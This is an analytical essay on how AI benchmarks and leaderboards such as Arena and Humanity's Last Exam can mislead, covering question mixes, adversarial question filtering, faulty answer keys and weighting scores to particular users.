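Giving each model a single strength score works only if the mix of questions stays the same. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated a case in which model B has a 90% chance of beating model D on one kind of task and a 20% chance on another. If a share s of the questions is of the first kind, B wins 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) of the contests, more than half when s is above 43%. Visitors could reverse the ranking just by changing what they ask. Arena's mix has changed a lot, with Russian prompts rising from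 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

The mix of questions on Arena also differs from what the general public would ask. Singh and colleagues note that many visitors are developers, who like puzzles and mathematics problems, and that Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters. A set of 33,000 conversations that Arena released included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

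### How often Arena's questions recur

Some Arena questions repeat, so a developer may be able to prepare a model for them even though new questions arrive every day. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, where several of the researchers work. Removing duplicates cut each month's prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

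Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 contests from May to December 2024, found that about 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from an earlier day.

These figures can all be correct, because they answer different questions.

| Finding | Where a repeat could occur | What counted as a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 20.14% removed as duplicates | Within the same month | An exact copy, or similarity above 0.95 |
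| 7.3% recurred | In the following month | An exact copy |
| 9% recurred | In the following month | An exact copy, or similarity above 0.95 |
| About 25% not new | On any earlier day | Similarity of 0.7 or more |

Much of the difference comes from repeats on the same day. Visitors often put a prompt to two models, vote, and then try the same prompt on another pair. The 20.14% includes these repeats, while Arena's 25% leaves them out. Arena also searched all earlier days for a match instead of a single month, and accepted looser matches, both of which raise its count. (The similarity scores come from different programs, so 0.7 on one may not mean quite the same as 0.7 on the other.)

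Some of the repeated prompts are greetings, which make up 2.1% of the total. Others are well-known challenges, such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry". Arena found that repeats rose in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and many visitors tried these challenges on it. Like Levesque's crocodile question, these challenges became familiar because they were once good at revealing models' weaknesses.

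Arena removes many repeated questions before it calculates the ratings. LMSYS, which then ran the website, explained in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) that first-time visitors often type "hello", which gave greetings too much weight. Removing repeated greetings makes sense because almost any model can return one, but it is also a choice about the mix of questions. The more repeats Arena removes, the less a popular question counts, and the further the ratings move from an average over what people type.

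### Training on Arena's questions

Singh and colleagues tested whether past prompts help a developer by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. Each version answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed set that Arena's organisers had selected from visitors' questions. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

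| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Memorised prompts probably explain only a small part of the gain. If 9% of the test prompts had close copies in the training data, and the model went from losing to winning on all of them, its win rate would rise by 9 points, but it rose by 26. Most of the gain must have come from learning the kinds of question that Arena's visitors ask, or the kinds of answer that the judge prefers.

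This resembles LeCun's account of how developers prepare for common questions. It isn't necessarily cheating, because a model that gets better at what people ask is more useful to them. The rating is misleading only if someone uses it to judge how well the model handles other questions.

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed the experiment in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the gain isn't evidence of how real visitors would vote because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation compares existing models, and doesn't establish that training that raises a model's scores from an AI judge would raise its scores from human voters as much. The experiment shows that a developer can tune a model to one mix of questions without improving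 it elsewhere, but the size of the effect on Arena itself is unknown.

The two sides also disagreed about private testing. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tried 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best of many noisy scores, that score will tend to be too high. LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and argued that it disappears as new votes arrive. Still, if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

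Llama 4 is an example of tuning to the test. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. Anyone who chose the released model because of the first ranking was relying on a different model's score.

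### Rankings on expert questions

In November 2025 Arena added a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts but far apart on expert ones.

| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
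| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Leaving ties aside, a 5-point lead means Grok would win about 51% of its contests with Claude on general prompts, while a 105-point lead means Claude would win about 65% on expert prompts. Detecting a difference between the two models would therefore take thousands of votes on everyday questions, but only a few dozen on expert ones.

Models that reason at length before answering had a median rating 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median for other models was 9 points lower. Exceptions included Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points on expert prompts without extended reasoning but only about 52 with it.

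These results support the idea that familiar questions can hide differences between models. They don't test premise 2, because a model's relative rating can rise on expert questions even if it answers them less accurately than general ones, as long as its rivals do even worse. They also don't show why the rankings differ. Expert users both ask the questions and vote on the answers, so the change could come from harder questions, better checking, or both. Arena could separate these effects by having experts vote on answers to general prompts and other visitors vote on answers to expert prompts.

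### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, created Humanity's Last Exam because models had nearly perfect scores on older tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of a question about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

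As with FrontierMath, contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had a reason to look for questions that models get wrong. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced questions that the models couldn't answer. These went on to human reviewers, and the final test has 2,500 questions. The first models tested on it scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, and Phan and colleagues say these scores are low "partially by design".

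According to Scale Labs, the organisers later removed questions that models with web search could answer, and replaced some of them from a reserve. This made the test even harder for chatbots that can search, because it removed rare questions whose answers are easy to find.

Suppose a model correctly answers 700 of 1,000 questions written by experts, and the makers of a test keep only the 300 it missed. If the model gives the same answers again, it scores zero on the test, although it can answer 70% of the experts' questions.

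In practice, a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose it always answers 650 of the questions correctly, always fails 250, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. On its first attempt it gets 700 right, as before, and the 300 it misses include about 50 of the uncertain questions. When it takes the test made up of those 300, it gets about 25 of the 50 right, for a score of 8%. Someone who reads only that the model scored 8% on questions from experts will badly underestimate it.

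The score then rises faster than the model improves. If a later version gets all the original 700 right and half of the other 300, the score rises from 70% to 85% on the full set, but from 8% to 50% on the test. If the later version instead failed 50 of the original 700, the test wouldn't show those failures, because it includes none of those questions.

Selecting questions this way also lowers the scores of the models used as filters more than those of other models. A second model that also gets 70% of the 1,000 questions right, but whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would correctly answer about 70% of the 300 that the first model got wrong. In practice, other models' advantage would be smaller, because real models share many of their errors and Humanity's Last Exam used several models as filters.

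Scores did rise quickly. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text-only questions, the highest of the models tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 came out later. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved the exam to its list of older tests and replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version split evenly between reasoning and knowledge (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*).

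*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, selects questions in nearly the opposite way. Its 544 prompts are so easy for people that a failure would be surprising, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently, on repeated attempts and on close variants of each prompt, the average was 85.8%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception. People need no expertise to check a count of mugs, but they miss these errors because they ask only once.

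### Disputed answer keys

Keeping the questions that models fail also keeps the questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 questions in the invented example have a wrong official answer. A model will rarely give that same wrong answer, so nearly all 30 end up among the 300 questions it misses. The share of questions with wrong official answers therefore rises from 3% in the full set to about 10% in the test.

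An error rate of 3% among the 70,000 attempts could become 16% among the 13,000 that the models failed. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but they didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the exam as a whole. The two figures cover different sets of questions, and scientists can disagree about an answer that isn't clearly wrong.

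Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to review all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 correct as published, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repaired and uncertain questions make up nearly three quarters of the total, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions were in fields where the reviewers couldn't settle the answer.

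The table shows accuracy before and after the repairs, first on all text-only questions and then on those whose wording or answer the reviewers changed.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed, original | Changed, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
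| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first among these four models. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, nearly 40 points. The faulty questions had therefore made all the models look weaker, some more so than others.

Scores on the repaired test may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and repair faulty questions, so they were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when the models had the right answer than when the models made the same mistake. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

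### Weighting each kind of question

Test makers can test each kind of question separately, then weight the results by how often the intended users ask each kind. This uses the same sum as apparent accuracy, but with measured values. With this method, they don't have to choose between accepting whatever people ask and keeping only the questions models fail.

In the example of the 1,000 expert questions, the makers could keep a sample of the 700 that the model answered correctly. They would then weight the model's score on that sample by 0.7 and its score on the 300 misses by 0.3. On a second attempt, the model gets about 96.4% of the first group and 8.3% of the second right, so its weighted score is 0.7 × 96.4% + 0.3 × 8.3%, which matches the true figure of 70%.

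Testing each kind separately also makes better use of a limited number of questions. If n_k questions of kind k are a random sample, w_k is that kind's weight and a_k the model's accuracy on it, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(Σ w_k² · a_k(1 − a_k) / n_k)

The example system from the start of the argument gets 97% of familiar questions right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar questions make up 5% of what the lay user asks and 60% of what the specialist asks. The table compares two ways of dividing 400 test questions for this system.

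| Familiar and unfamiliar questions in the test | Margin for the lay user's accuracy | Margin for the specialist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 380 and 20, matching the lay user's mix | ±2.0 points | ±13.2 points |
| 200 and 200 | ±2.3 points | ±4.3 points |

With the even split, the lay user's estimate is barely less precise and the specialist's is three times as precise. The test also needs to be run only once, because each reader can apply their own weights to the same results.

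Choosing how much weight to give each subject is the difficult part. In its overall index of models, Artificial Analysis gives coding, knowledge work, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages in the ChatGPT study, so the index could mislead a typical ChatGPT user, though its weight on coding is closer to how people use Claude. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on their test, but that score is little guide to how well it would do for an insurance clerk.

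*MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) includes more questions on subjects that people often ask about on the web. The researchers first trained a language model to recognise questions in a huge collection of web pages, and it found about 2 million. After another model filtered these, a program matched each remaining question with the one closest in meaning from a pool of existing benchmarks, where the right answers were already known. The final test has 4,000 questions.

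MixEval's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's, and a harder version with 1,000 questions reached 0.96. MixEval needed no human votes and cost far less. But it can match a question someone asks online with an exam question that covers the same subject in a different form. A question about how to get moss off a lawn, for example, might be matched with one about how mosses reproduce. Questions that people publish on web pages may also differ from those they type privately to a chatbot.

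Agreement with Arena is an odd standard for a test meant to represent everyone, because Ni and colleagues themselves found that Arena's users asked more technical questions than people on the wider web. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how often any model is right, so two tests can agree on which model is best and still lead a user to expect very different accuracy from it.

### Benchmark questions in people's own words

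Even a well-chosen set of questions can give the wrong score if people would ask them differently. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had participants answer MMLU questions after chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It also tested both models on the full text of each question without a person involved. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgments, and the complete dataset has 7,336 conversations.

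When the models answered on their own, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person more or less copying the question and submitting the model's answer.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. The person had usually asked a related but different question, often leaving out a detail needed to solve the problem.

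People also corrected some of the models' errors, more often with Llama, which made more errors. They sometimes got the right answer by rephrasing a question that the model almost always failed alone. Chatting with a model helped more than it hurt. People corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong on their own, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

This is a problem for the argument about familiar questions, as is the medical experiment in which people using a model did worse than the model alone. A lay user may choose an easy subject but describe the problem badly, and so see less of the model's ability than a benchmark measures. The better model loses more correct answers this way because it had more to begin with. However, the participants were paid to answer someone else's questions, and may have known less about which details mattered than people do with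 their own problems. Both models are also old, and newer ones might ask for the missing detail.

A model can score differently in a chat app even when the questions are worded identically. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that testers normally use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. Companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on a website, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the gap by changing the models' instructions or settings.

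### Borrowing an expert's questions

A person without specialist knowledge can judge a chatbot more as an expert would by using an expert's questions and marking criteria. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) provides 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, health care, law and education, each with a rubric listing what a good answer must contain. A rubric lets people mark answers they couldn't have written, but it can't cover every possible mistake, and a benchmark's tasks may not be the ones a particular user needs.

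A small private test can fit the user better. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with pensions could ask a pension adviser for 20 questions that clients have actually asked, ten routine and ten unusual. These are better than questions the adviser invents to defeat a chatbot, because those would be selected in the same way as the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The adviser should write down the answers, and the important points in each, before seeing the chatbot's.

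The user then asks the questions in their own words, in the app they intend to use, and marks the replies against the adviser's notes. The adviser should recheck every reply that disagrees with the notes, in case the notes are wrong, and a few that seemed to pass, in case the notes missed an error. Keeping the questions off the web makes them useful for testing later models.

Suppose the chatbot gets all ten routine questions right and six of the ten unusual ones. For a client whose questions are 90% routine, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%. For a client with an old and complicated pension scheme, whose questions are 80% unusual, it is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. These estimates are rough, since six right out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A test this small can't reliably show which of two good chatbots is better, but it would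 give the second client a reason to have the adviser check an answer before acting on it.
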